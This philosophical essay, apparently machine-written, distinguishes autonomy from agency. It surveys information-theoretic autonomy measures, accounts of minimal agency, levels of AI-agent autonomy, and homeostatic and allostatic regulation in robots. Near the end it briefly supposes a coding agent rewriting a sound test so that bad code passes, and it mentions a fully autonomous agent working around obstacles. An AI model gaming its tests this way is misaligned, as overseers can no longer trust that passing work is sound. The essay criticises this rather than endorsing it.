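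Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predation, in which autonomy increased as the agents adapted through evolution. He also simulated a flock, using a companion measure called G-emergence, which is high when a process both depends on its underlying causes and is autonomous from them. The flock showed emergence in this sense, and the flock as a whole also influenced its members. These results match what most people would expect, which gives the measure some support. However, the predation simulation can't show that the measure tracks autonomy rather than some other product of evolution, such as better memory.

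Both measures can give misleadingly large values. A perfectly regular clock can be predicted from its past without error, so its G-autonomy is infinite. The information measure has a similar problem outside toy examples. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) shows that for a deterministic system with continuous states, the mutual information between successive states grows without limit as the measurements get finer. A robot could therefore score higher just because more precise sensors recorded it.

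### The clock has no goals

A clock wrongly counts as highly autonomous on these measures. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, found the same problem with a tape player. It does not respond to a musician who plays along, and its output can be predicted perfectly from its own past, yet nobody thinks it decides what to play.

Bown and Martin consider excluding anything completely predictable. Bertschinger and colleagues had gone further, requiring an adaptive system to be "capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment". They had noticed that an observer who knows what is best for a well-adapted system in a given environment may be able to predict its behaviour from the environment alone.

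This excludes the clock, but only by bringing in objectives, which the formula doesn't include. The formula reflects only whether different things can happen in the same environment. Bown and Martin point out that a tape could be enormously long and varied, so unpredictability doesn't reliably distinguish a recording from a musician. Someone still has to judge whether the variety comes from objectives, and whose objectives they are.

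In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) define autonomy as the degree to which the environment doesn't determine a system's behaviour and "thus" the degree to which the system determines its own goals. They cite both Bertschinger and Seth, but neither measure supports that inference. A clock meets the first part of the definition but has no goals to determine.

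### Choosing the system and the variables

All these measures require deciding in advance what counts as the system and what counts as its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues came to doubt this "seemingly innocent" distinction during their own analysis. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) also start from it in the related measures they propose in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They assume that the division stays constant and leave growing systems for later work.

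Krakauer and colleagues prove that moving part of the environment into the system never lowers A or A*, so choosing the boundary with the highest score gives no reason to stop enlarging the system. Two unrelated clocks, treated as one system, score 2 bits. Krakauer and colleagues reply that a penalty for size would give a stopping point, and that they weren't trying to find the best boundary. They wanted several ways of detecting individuals, including individuals without a membrane or skin. That is a fair reply for a biologist surveying a microbial mat, but someone would have to choose the penalty, and a different penalty could give a different individual.

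Where we draw the line between agent and environment matters for the software agent among the six test cases. Its language model selects each step from the text of the session so far, and that text can be described as either the agent's memory or part of its environment. If it counts as memory, the agent's own state determines much of what it does next, but if it counts as environment, the agent's state adds little or nothing.

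The choice of variables and timescale can also reverse a result. Bown and Martin describe a driverless car whose passenger talks on the phone. Second by second, the passenger's activity doesn't help predict the car's speed, while the car's own past predicts it well. At half-hour intervals, the passenger's commands (café, school, shops, home) predict the car's location very well, and the car's measured autonomy disappears. The tape player loses its high score in the same way if the analyst records which tape is in it, whether it is playing and how loud it is, since a person controls all of these.

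Sometimes the chosen variables can't describe what matters most. Bertschinger and colleagues applied their measure to gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of squares in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. In open space, a glider's present state predicts its next one, so it scores well. Most collisions destroy it, but a measure based only on the glider's state can't represent a glider that no longer exists, so it misses this fragility.

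### What the numbers can show

Researchers can use the scores to compare systems once the boundary, variables and timescale are fixed. Albantakis evolved small artificial neural networks, with at most four hidden units, to steer along a path marked with turn symbols. The symbols for left and right stayed the same in one version of the task but changed at random from trial to trial in two others, so in those an agent usually did best by working out their meaning and remembering it. She ran 50 evolutions for each version and analysed the 97 final agents that completed every path.

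Albantakis calculated A using four steps of the agents' sensor readings to stand in for the environment. Agents that faced fixed symbols scored about 0 bits, and those that faced changing symbols scored about 1. The extra bit probably represents the remembered meaning of a symbol. The agents got that meaning from their surroundings, so including a longer history of readings might reduce the score to zero again. Albantakis warns that with enough history, the measure may capture only random noise. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. Her objection seems right if autonomy is to include learning from experience, since otherwise everything an agent learned would count as outside control.

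Ingel and colleagues followed programs during training. One collected food on a five-by-five grid, and another had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. Some components of the scores correlated strongly with the reward the programs earned and with how the programs behaved when their observations were disturbed. Such a score can therefore show what task performance alone would not, such as whether a program relies on its memory or on its current observations.

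The measure A can't capture everything about how an agent works. In Albantakis's study, A hardly varied among agents that had evolved for the same version of the task, but the causal version of A varied considerably. She calculated the causal version by setting the networks to states they might never enter during the task. Two agents could follow the path equally well and still differ in how far their own mechanisms determined what they did.

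## How autonomy differs from agency

The one-bit clock scores well on self-determination, but hardly anyone would say that it acts. If it doesn't, a system can have at least one kind of autonomy without agency. Whether this holds for other kinds, and whether agency can exist without autonomy, depends on how agency is defined, and researchers use at least three definitions.

### Acting for reasons, and seeming to

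Most philosophers of action start from intention. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. Donald Davidson added in the 1960s that the reason, a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, also causes the action.

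Davidson counted an event as somebody's action if it was intentional under some description. Suppose a man empties a cup of coffee into the sink, thinking it is tea. He pours away the coffee by mistake, but this is still his action because he meant to empty the cup. If someone had jogged his elbow and made him spill the coffee into the sink, the spill would not have been his action.

This standard conception excludes the bacterium, which has no reasons, and probably most machines. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this conception also can't establish the autonomous agency of groups, or of people combined with machines.

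Daniel Dennett's definition is instrumental, meaning that it depends on what helps an observer predict. In what he calls the intentional stance, the observer treats a thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. An opponent can't trace a chess program's calculations during a game, but can ask which move would best help it win. Saying that a lectern stays put because it wants to, however, predicts nothing people didn't already know.

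On this definition, it doesn't matter where the goals came from. The chess program is just as predictable if its programmers gave it the aim of winning. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) judge the goals of current AI systems "more apparent than real". They also describe Dennett's agents as pursuing self-defined objectives, which adds a condition that his definition doesn't include.

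### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde wanted a definition that applied to a cell without crediting it with beliefs and didn't depend on what an observer finds useful. They proposed three conditions that together are enough for minimal agency.

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, lamp, pen and computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as units only because their parts are joined and a designer judges the whole by some standard of performance.

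Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of its interactions with the environment. Identifying which side supplies the energy is not a reliable test of this, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind carries it. Measuring statistical influence, as Seth does, has trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls, because gravity dominates both descents and the two move in much the same way once they are in the air.

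Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a change in the conditions of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, so the system and the environment have symmetrical roles. The equation for Δp breaks this symmetry because it describes the system altering one or more of those conditions during some period T. For example, gravity causes a diver's free fall, but the diver creates the conditions for it by pushing off solid ground.

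Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a standard of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body, but they meet no standard that the body sets, so they aren't actions.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
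| Cell that benefits from passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Agency that rests on biological autonomy

The full definition derives these conditions from constitutive autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. The organisation is an operationally closed network of processes, each of which would run down in isolation. This network explains the agent's individuality. It also explains the agent's norms, because some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. The asymmetry comes from the agent's regulation of its exchanges.

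Agency therefore requires constitutive autonomy and something more. On this basis, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a line of development from self-maintaining protocells (very simple cell-like systems) to human autonomy.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also start from biological organisation, but they treat agency as a part of autonomy rather than an addition to it. They call agency the interactive dimension of autonomy, by which an organism maintains itself in its environment. On their account, an autonomous system needs both a self-producing metabolism and agency.

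Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises a function somebody else fixed should not serve as a model of agency. This rules out most robots, but their account doesn't require an agent to be alive. A network of habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain itself in the way agency requires, which they see as an opportunity for robotics.

They also admit to gaps in the definition. It isn't clear how a system can respond to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole, or how to treat a reflex, which helps an animal but may work independently of the rest of its body. A modeller can also often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as an ordinary variable, and this choice affects whether any asymmetry appears.

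### Cummins on the observer

Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, takes the point about the observer much further. He belongs to the enactive school of cognitive science, which explains the mind through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies, and he thinks his colleagues have confused the two concepts. In 2008 Rohde and Stewart tried to base attributions of autonomy on the mechanisms that generate it, and a year later Rohde and her co-authors did the same for agency. Muntean and Wright had already complained in 2007 that the two were being conflated.

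Cummins takes autonomy to be organisational closure, which tornados and flames might have. Calling something an agent adds the claim that it strives for something, and he finds nothing in the usual textbook account of a bacterium's mechanism to justify that claim. A designer could just as well have made the sugar sensor, the means of swimming and the link between them. Scientists describe the swimming as purposeful because they take the bacterium's point of view, from which sugar is good.

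He then reconsiders the cases in the table. If the system is the whole cat family, the movement that warms the kitten starts inside it, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. The tremor belongs to an oscillating part of the body, not to the whole body, and even less to the person. In the osmosis case, he suspects circular reasoning, because the verb "modulate" already implies somebody who modulates.

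The charge of circularity seems the weakest of these. The formal definition treats modulation as just a change in the constraints on an interaction that depends on the system, which a river makes when it reshapes its banks. The cat family is also a doubtful example, as Cummins concedes, because it may not be an autonomous system, since a mother cat goes on living without her kittens. But he is right that the verdicts depend on how someone frames the case, and the admission about conditions and variables supports him.

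Cummins objects to attributing agency rigidly because people belong to several systems at once. In a doubles match, some of what a tennis player does makes sense for that player's body, some for the pair, and some for all four people on court. Cummins would regard the player and the pair as agents, but not the four together. Anyone who always attributes agency to individual humans will miss the pair and its values.

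Cummins recommends attributing autonomy in a detached way, based on observation. He thinks attributing agency means taking sides, because it involves treating some of a system's relations with its surroundings as good or bad for the system, and it expresses some empathy.

That contrast is slightly overstated, because scores for self-determination change with the boundary and timescale an analyst picks, and Cummins accepts that attributions of autonomy also depend on the scale of observation. The attributions differ more in what they commit a person to. For example, a person can say that a flame keeps itself going without implying that it would be worse off if it went out.

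If agency depends on framing, it might not be a property of systems. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or purely a description that observers apply to them. Cummins leans towards the second view, but he thinks observers still need a system with some identity of its own to attribute agency to.

### Autonomy as one ingredient of agency

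Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also make autonomy part of agency, but their autonomy has nothing to do with self-production. They wanted to discuss whether software can do good or evil without first settling whether it has free will or mental states. They give three criteria for an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus.
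- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features chosen to describe it. Someone who watches only a radiator sees the thermostat turn it on without any stimulus, while someone who also reads the room temperature sees the thermostat respond to it every time. An ordinary thermostat may therefore be autonomous under the first description but not the second. It isn't an agent under either, because its switching rule never changes.

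Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, illustrates the criteria with a self-driving car that receives news of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. He counts this as autonomy because nobody else tells the system to change. But news of an obstacle is a stimulus, so the example shows that the car can act independently of the driver, not that it can change state without a stimulus.

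Figà-Talamanca objects to Floridi and Sanders using the example of an octopus's tentacles, which contain about three-fifths of its nervous system. When an octopus fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that a tentacle meets all of their three criteria but isn't an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus does. He thinks AI systems depend in a similar way on the people who use them and the wider arrangements in which they operate.

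Something can depend on a larger whole and still be an agent. A goalkeeper's dives make sense only as part of a team's game, yet the goalkeeper is an agent. The tentacle differs because it has no aims apart from the octopus's. So the objection works only if an agent needs aims of its own, and none of the three criteria requires that.

### Agency as a precondition of full autonomy

Writers on personal autonomy usually assume that people can act, and ask what more they need to govern themselves. Formosa and colleagues describe a progression from basic agency to full autonomy. Basic agency, which they attribute to bacteria, is goal-directed action that responds to the environment. Full autonomy also requires an agent to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and examine and revise its values.

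In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit can drink a drop of water now or later. He is an agent because he makes a choice and acts on it, but he isn't fully autonomous because his options are so poor that he isn't directing his own life.

Formosa and colleagues accept both this view and Floridi and Sanders's, though one may look like the reverse of the other. They adopt the three criteria for basic agency, in which "autonomy" means acting without constant outside direction, and then build full autonomy, or self-government, on that base. The two views are compatible because they use "autonomy" in these different senses.

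They also recognise a "basic machine autonomy", which means little more than working without an operator, and they attribute it to self-driving cars. But they deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, so on their account machines already have autonomy in this sense without being agents.

### Agency and autonomy as separate design choices

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats agency and autonomy as properties that can be adjusted separately. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" can mean any impetus for action. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

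Suppose one agent can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of calculations unsupervised. Another has many tools but asks its user for feedback before going further. The second agent has more agency than the first but less autonomy.

Their five levels of autonomy are based on the user's role. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and it gets the same request, to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

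| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the results, or takes over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which topics to pursue | Comments, pauses it and requests changes |
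| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login or permission for a consequential step | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the log or switches it off |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues have good grounds for calling autonomy a design decision. They are grading what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-directedness.

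Their notion of agency is less convincing. They measure it largely by the tools an agent has, so an agent that can affect more has more agency. A prisoner can affect much less than a free person, but on Davidson's account, a prisoner pacing a cell is just as much an agent. "Reach" might be a better word for what the calculator agent lacks.

The proposed test for autonomy also reintroduces ability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it at level 5 if it succeeds on enough of the tasks. If it doesn't, a user becomes more involved in each round until it succeeds. A poor agent designed never to consult anyone would get a low rating, because it would keep failing alone. The test measures how much help the agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much user involvement the designer built in.

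Autonomy and agency aren't fully independent. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that a developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. A tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent should ask before acting.

### Testing for a double dissociation

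Neuropsychologists use double dissociation to test whether two abilities are separate. If one patient can recognise faces but not objects, and another can recognise objects but not faces, neither ability can simply depend on the other. A double dissociation between autonomy and agency would require one thing that acts without being autonomous and another that is autonomous without acting. The results for the six test cases follow.

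| Case | Acts for reasons? | Do beliefs and desires help to predict it? | Meets the three minimal conditions? | Works unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely | No | Yes |
| Remotely driven rover | No | Barely; its commands predict it better | No | No |
| Robot vacuum | No | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | No | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
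| Language-model agent that writes software | Disputed | Yes | No | Depends on the approvals it needs |

The best candidate for agency without autonomy is a software agent whose user must approve every command. The user can still predict what it will propose from its goals, so it remains an agent on the instrumental definition. On the standard conception, whether it is an agent depends on whether software has intentions, but a human example avoids that question. A trainee surgeon whose supervisor must approve every cut still acts intentionally.

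Once the user approves a command, the software runs it and bases its next proposal on the result, so it is acting as well as making suggestions. If it only displayed commands for the user to type in, the user would be doing all the acting.

An unsupervised thermostat is the obvious candidate for autonomy without agency. It runs without an operator, but it does not act for reasons, and the norm it meets is a target temperature set by a person. Under the instrumental definition, however, it could count as a very poor agent.

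Each account of the relation allows different combinations.

| Account | Agency without autonomy | Autonomy without agency |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Ruled out | Possible: a clock that nothing outside affects |
| Personal autonomy, as Formosa and colleagues describe it | Possible: the man in the pit | Ruled out for full autonomy |
| Feng and colleagues | Possible: a capable agent that must always ask | Only approached: the calculator agent has little agency, but some |
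| Barandiaran and colleagues | Ruled out | Possible: a cell that rebuilds itself but doesn't regulate its exchanges |
| Moreno and Mossio | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Therefore, if autonomy means working without supervision and agency means acting for reasons, each can exist without the other. This doesn't show that agency can exist without constitutive autonomy. A sheepdog that waits for a whistle before each move has little independence from the shepherd, but it still produces and maintains itself, so Barandiaran and colleagues can still call it an agent under their definition.

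Using "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably hides differences that matter in practice. A developer who says a program has become "more autonomous" may have given it a web browser or may have removed the requirement that it ask permission, and these changes call for different precautions. An agent with little autonomy may still be able to do a lot. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

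Calling a machine an agent merely because it runs unattended encourages people to look for its intentions when something goes wrong. If a thermostat overheats a nursery, the useful questions are who set it, who installed it and whether it was faulty.

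## Muntean and Wright: autonomy as a product of regulation

A thermostat can run unattended without acting for reasons, so it can have autonomy without agency. In *Autonomous agency, AI, and allostasis* (2007), the philosophers Ioan Muntean and Cory Wright used this distinction to address the older puzzle of how a machine could govern itself when its parts determine everything it does. The paper appeared in *Mechanicism and Autonomy*, a special issue of *Pragmatics & Cognition* on what we can learn from robotics about human thought and action.

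Muntean and Wright claim that mechanism and autonomy seem opposed only when people conflate autonomy with agency. Separating the two, they think, makes it clearer how autonomy could emerge from complex forms of control, especially homeostatic regulation, which holds an internal variable such as temperature near a set value. They encourage roboticists to keep borrowing ideas from biology, and they most recommend allostasis, in which a system stays viable by changing the set values themselves, usually ahead of an expected demand.

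### The apparent conflict

Muntean and Wright's abstract states these claims but not the steps connecting them, so the argument below and the reply to it are inferences from the abstract.

1. A robot is a mechanism.
2. The parts of a mechanism, and their arrangement, fix what it does in any given surroundings.
3. An autonomous system determines for itself what it does.
4. If its parts fix what a system does, the system does not determine this for itself.
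5. Therefore no robot is autonomous.

If human bodies are mechanisms too, the same argument implies that people lack autonomy, so at least one premise is probably false. Premise 4 is the most doubtful, though it is appealing if autonomy is a kind of agency, because an action needs somebody to perform it. A robot contains motors, wires and code, and once these explain the whole movement, there seems to be nothing left for an agent to do.

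The premise is much less plausible when agency is not involved. A body controls its temperature by sweating, though nobody decides to sweat. A physiologist who explains what the glands and nerves do has explained how the body controls its temperature. It would be odd to object that the body doesn't control it because the glands produce the sweat. If autonomy is control of this kind, finding the responsible parts tells us how a system determines itself.

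Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, discuss a similar argument: everything in an autonomous system obeys the laws of physics, so the laws it is supposed to set for itself must be just a convenient way of talking. They reply that this relies on too rigid a reading of "law" and "system". Physical processes can form structures that then constrain those same processes, as a whirlpool steers the water that makes it up. They add that proponents of the argument favour our experience of a law-governed world over our equally reliable experience of purposeful behaviour, without giving a reason. The point about structures is more persuasive, because a reliable experience can still mislead, as when the sun seems to circle the earth.

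The word "only" in Muntean and Wright's diagnosis may be too strong. On Davidson's account, reasons cause actions, so actions belong to chains of causes. Someone who accepts this can treat autonomy as a kind of agency without seeing any conflict with mechanism. Separating autonomy from agency helps most with readers who think an agent must start a chain of causes from nothing.

The conflation is common. For example, *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes "agency" as the general term for behavioural autonomy. With that vocabulary, nobody could ask whether a machine that works unattended is also an agent.

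### Mechanisms that control other mechanisms

Leonardo Bich and William Bechtel took up the wider dispute in *Mechanism, autonomy and biological explanation* (2021). Mechanists explain a phenomenon such as the heartbeat by showing how the parts involved work together. Theorists of biological autonomy ask how the whole organism keeps itself going. Bich and Bechtel think each group needs the other, because studying a single mechanism can miss what switches it on and off, and a study of only the whole may say little about how its components keep the organism going.

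They connect the two approaches partly through constraint and control. A constraint channels a flow of energy or matter, as a pipe channels water. A tap is a constraint that can vary. Control occurs when one mechanism alters a constraint in another, depending on something it has measured. Jason Winning and Bechtel argued in a 2018 paper that such variable constraints are the basis of a mechanism's causal powers. They thought existing accounts of mechanisms couldn't deal with networks in which many controllers act on one another.

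This makes premise 2 look less threatening. The parts of a body still determine what happens, but some of them do so by rearranging others. A hormone, for example, can open a channel that was closed a minute ago, so the arrangement of the parts depends on what the body has recently detected. The gears of a wind-up toy, by contrast, constrain each other in the same way at every turn.

Bich and Bechtel were writing about organisms. The link they draw doesn't show that any robot is autonomous, because a tap with a sensor also alters a constraint according to a measurement.

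### Feedback and Ashby's homeostat

The simplest control of this sort is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far a variable is from its target and acts to reduce the difference. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, describe its components: a set point, a comparator that compares the current value with it, and effectors that respond to a difference. In a heating system, these are the temperature set on the dial, the thermostat's switch and the boiler.

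Suppose that each hour a heater raises a room's temperature by half the gap between the set point s and the present temperature x, while the cold takes away d degrees:

next x = x − d + 0.5(s − x)

With a set point of 20 and no loss of heat, a room at 20 degrees stays there. If the room then loses one degree an hour overnight, its temperature falls to 19, 18.5 and 18.25, and eventually settles at 18. At that point the heater, which makes up half the gap each hour, replaces the one degree lost. Because the heater responds only to an error, it keeps working only while an error remains. Better controllers also add up past errors and can close the gap, but they too can respond only after an error appears.

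Vernon and colleagues trace the biological version to Claude Bernard, who wrote in the nineteenth century that all vital mechanisms have one purpose, to keep the conditions of life constant. Walter Cannon later coined the word "homeostasis" for this. Many biologists now use the word more loosely, to mean keeping a variable within a range that allows the organism to survive and function well.

Robert Lowe and Tom Ziemke, two of Vernon's co-authors, had already proposed with Anthony Morse that an agent's autonomy rests on a hierarchy of such processes, from metabolic reflexes through drives to emotions and feelings. For example, when a person's blood sugar falls, hormones release stored sugar. A hungry person goes to the kitchen, and someone worried about an empty fridge may go to the shop before they are hungry. The hierarchy is one way to picture how autonomy might emerge from complex control,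 although Vernon and colleagues describe it as a schema, not a detailed design.

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could repair its own feedback. It had four connected units, each with a needle whose position affected the current flowing to the others. As long as the needles stayed near the middle, the connections kept their settings. If a needle swung too far, a stepping switch kept changing that unit's settings, more or less at random, until the needles settled. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two needles together, the machine usually found a new stable arrangement.

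A thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room until somebody rewired it, whereas a homeostat would try other settings. Ashby called this capacity ultrastability. It requires two loops, one that corrects the variables and a slower one that, when the corrections fail, changes how they work.

The homeostat searches blindly, and only after something has gone wrong. An animal that tried a new response only once its temperature was dangerous would often die. Ashby also decided how far a needle could swing before the switch operated.

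### Allostasis

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" in 1988 for what they called stability through change. Their best-known example is blood pressure, which they thought the brain adjusts to suit the demand it expects. A healthy person's pressure falls during sleep and rises for a demanding task. Both changes would be errors if the body's job were to keep pressure at one correct value.

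According to Vernon and colleagues, Sterling says in his later work that brain areas for planning and decision-making can override signals of a local imbalance. The brain can increase blood flow to one of its own regions before any error signal arrives. It also coordinates many organs at once, whereas in the classic picture they shared resources through separate adjustments. Behaviour around pain is similarly predictive, since people usually change what they are doing before they damage any tissue.

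In his lecture *Navigating the Mazes of Autonomy and Embodiment in Cognitive Systems*, Vernon (2013) summed up the difference as one between adjusting to an event and adjusting before it occurs. His diagram of allostasis adds prior knowledge and a prediction to the ordinary feedback loop.

In the heated room, for example, if the controller predicts that the room will lose one degree an hour overnight, it can raise its set point from 20 to 22 as the loss begins. Each hour, the heater then adds half the two-degree gap, which replaces the lost degree and keeps the room at 20 all night. But if the forecast is wrong and the night is so mild that the room loses no heat, the room will gradually warm to 22.

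Sterling proposed allostasis as a potential replacement for homeostasis as the core model of bodily regulation, but Vernon and colleagues allow that the two may be complementary. The heated room example fits the second view better, because the feedback loop still controls the heating and the forecast only changes the loop's target. Vernon and colleagues also cite Muntean and Wright, alongside Sterling, for the point that homeostasis works at the simpler level of negative feedback.

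Lowe, Dodig-Crnkovic and Almer (2017), in *Predictive Regulation in Affective and Adaptive Behaviour*, extend Ashby's idea to what they call allostatic ultrastable systems. A homeostat of this kind could reorganise itself when it predicted that a needle would go out of bounds, rather than after it had.

Predictive processing is one theory of how the brain produces such expectations. According to *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and uses the errors to correct its models of what causes those inputs. Anil Seth applied this to signals from inside the body. There, the brain can also remove an error by acting, moving the body towards a predicted heart rate, for example. If he is right, a set value in the body is a kind of prediction, and the brain changes it by predicting something else.

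### A solar robot at night

Two imaginary robots work outdoors and recharge at a solar charger that supplies no power after dark. Each uses 4 per cent of a full battery per hour, whatever it is doing, and the night lasts ten hours.

One of them goes to the charger whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent. It has 25 per cent left at dusk, so it keeps working. An hour and a quarter later it drops below its threshold and drives to the charger, which is now useless. It stops 6.25 hours after dusk (25 ÷ 4), with 3.75 hours of darkness left.

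The other robot raises its threshold to 45 per cent well before dusk, which gives it time to charge to at least that level. It uses 40 per cent overnight, so it reaches dawn with at least 5 per cent left. The two robots have the same feedback loop and differ only in the set value and when it changes.

The second robot depends on its forecast. A twelve-hour night would use 48 per cent, so a robot that started the night with 45 per cent would stop after 11.25 hours. Its designer could therefore have it record the length of each night and use those records to set the threshold.

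A robot with a constant threshold of 45 per cent would also have survived the ten-hour night. But each time it returned to the charger during the day, it would still have had enough charge for another 6.25 hours of work before reaching 20 per cent. In this example, allostasis lets the robot be cautious only when caution is useful. This matters more the less a designer knows about the conditions in which the robot will work.

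In Bradshaw's terms, raising the threshold makes the robot more self-sufficient, because it needs rescuing less often, but not more self-directed, because its owner gives it no more authority than before.

### Simulated animals and self-instructing agents

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, compared the two kinds of regulation in a small society of simulated animals across several changing environments. The homeostatic animals were purely reactive. The allostatic ones had internal signals modelled on hormones such as cortisol, involved in the stress response, and oxytocin, involved in social bonding. These signals carried information from the environment and from encounters with other animals, and altered how each animal regulated itself.

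The allostatic animals were more viable than the reactive ones, including when the regulation was social. They reorganised in response to environmental and social "noise", the fluctuations that a reactive system only counteracts.

This supports Muntean and Wright's practical advice, at least for simulated worlds that keep changing. The comparison was with purely reactive animals, so it does not show how allostasis would do against a simpler precaution such as the permanently high threshold. Better viability also does not always mean more autonomy, since a zoo animal may well live longer than a wild one without being more autonomous.

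Di Paolo and Iizuka ask how an agent comes to do something new without being told to. They observe that most robotics research concerns coping, in which an agent is absorbed in a task and ignores distractions. But coping ends when the agent succeeds or gives up, and the next goal doesn't always follow at once. A person who has put down a page and is looking around may hear a car horn, look out of the window, notice the neglected garden and decide to work on it. The same horn would have made no difference while they were busy with the page. Di Paolo and Iizuka therefore think an autonomous agent moves between coping and a more open state in which small events can give it a new aim.

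They explored this with evolutionary robotics, in which the researcher chooses a measure of success instead of writing the robot's controller, and a program then varies and selects controllers over many generations. One of their models was an agent that could give itself instructions. They concluded that the result was fragile because the model treated autonomy as a function the agent carries out, when it should be a property of how the whole agent is organised. If one component issues instructions and the rest follow them, the agent is no less obedient than it would be with an outside operator.

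Their alternative was a model of preference based on homeostatic adaptation. Iizuka and Di Paolo describe such a model in another 2007 paper, *Toward Spinozist Robotics*. The connections in a simulated robot's neural network stayed fixed while its activity was within either of two regions, and changed when it was outside them. Artificial evolution linked each region to a different light-seeking behaviour. The robot's movements affected what it sensed, which affected its neural activity. When that activity left a stable region, the connections changed, and so did the movements. The robot kept one preference for a while and then switched, although no single component contained the preference or controlled the change.

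This model is the more interesting of the two for Muntean and Wright's second claim, that autonomy can emerge from regulation. As in Ashby's homeostat, the same process that keeps a pattern stable also produces a new one when stability fails. However, Di Paolo and Iizuka chose which behaviours evolution would reward. They distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it, and they think neither of their agents comes close to being an instance.

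### How much regulation is enough

If regulation were enough for autonomy, too many things would qualify. In the doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave objects that pendulums, like people, are stable under disturbance. A defender can reply that gravity simply pulls a pendulum back, and nothing in it compares its position with a set value. This reply excludes pendulums but not thermostats, which do make such a comparison. Muntean and Wright's phrase "complex forms of control" suggests that they want more than a single control loop, and the obvious candidate is the ability to change set values. The six test cases differ in whether they have this ability.

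| Case | Does it correct deviations? | Does it change its own set values? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Remotely driven rover | Not in its driving; the operators do it | No |
| Robot vacuum | Yes, when its battery runs low | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | To a degree; it keeps updating the sugar level with which it compares the present one |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes; a runner's heart speeds up before the race starts |
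| Language-model agent that writes software | Yes, when its code fails a test | It can rewrite the test |

This ordering, with the human at the top and the rover at the bottom, is fairly sensible, but the software agent is harder to place. It changes a set value whether it corrects a faulty test or rewrites a sound one so that bad code will pass. The first change improves its standard, but hardly anybody would call the second better self-government. A change of set values counts as allostasis only if it helps maintain something else, such as a runner's oxygen supply.

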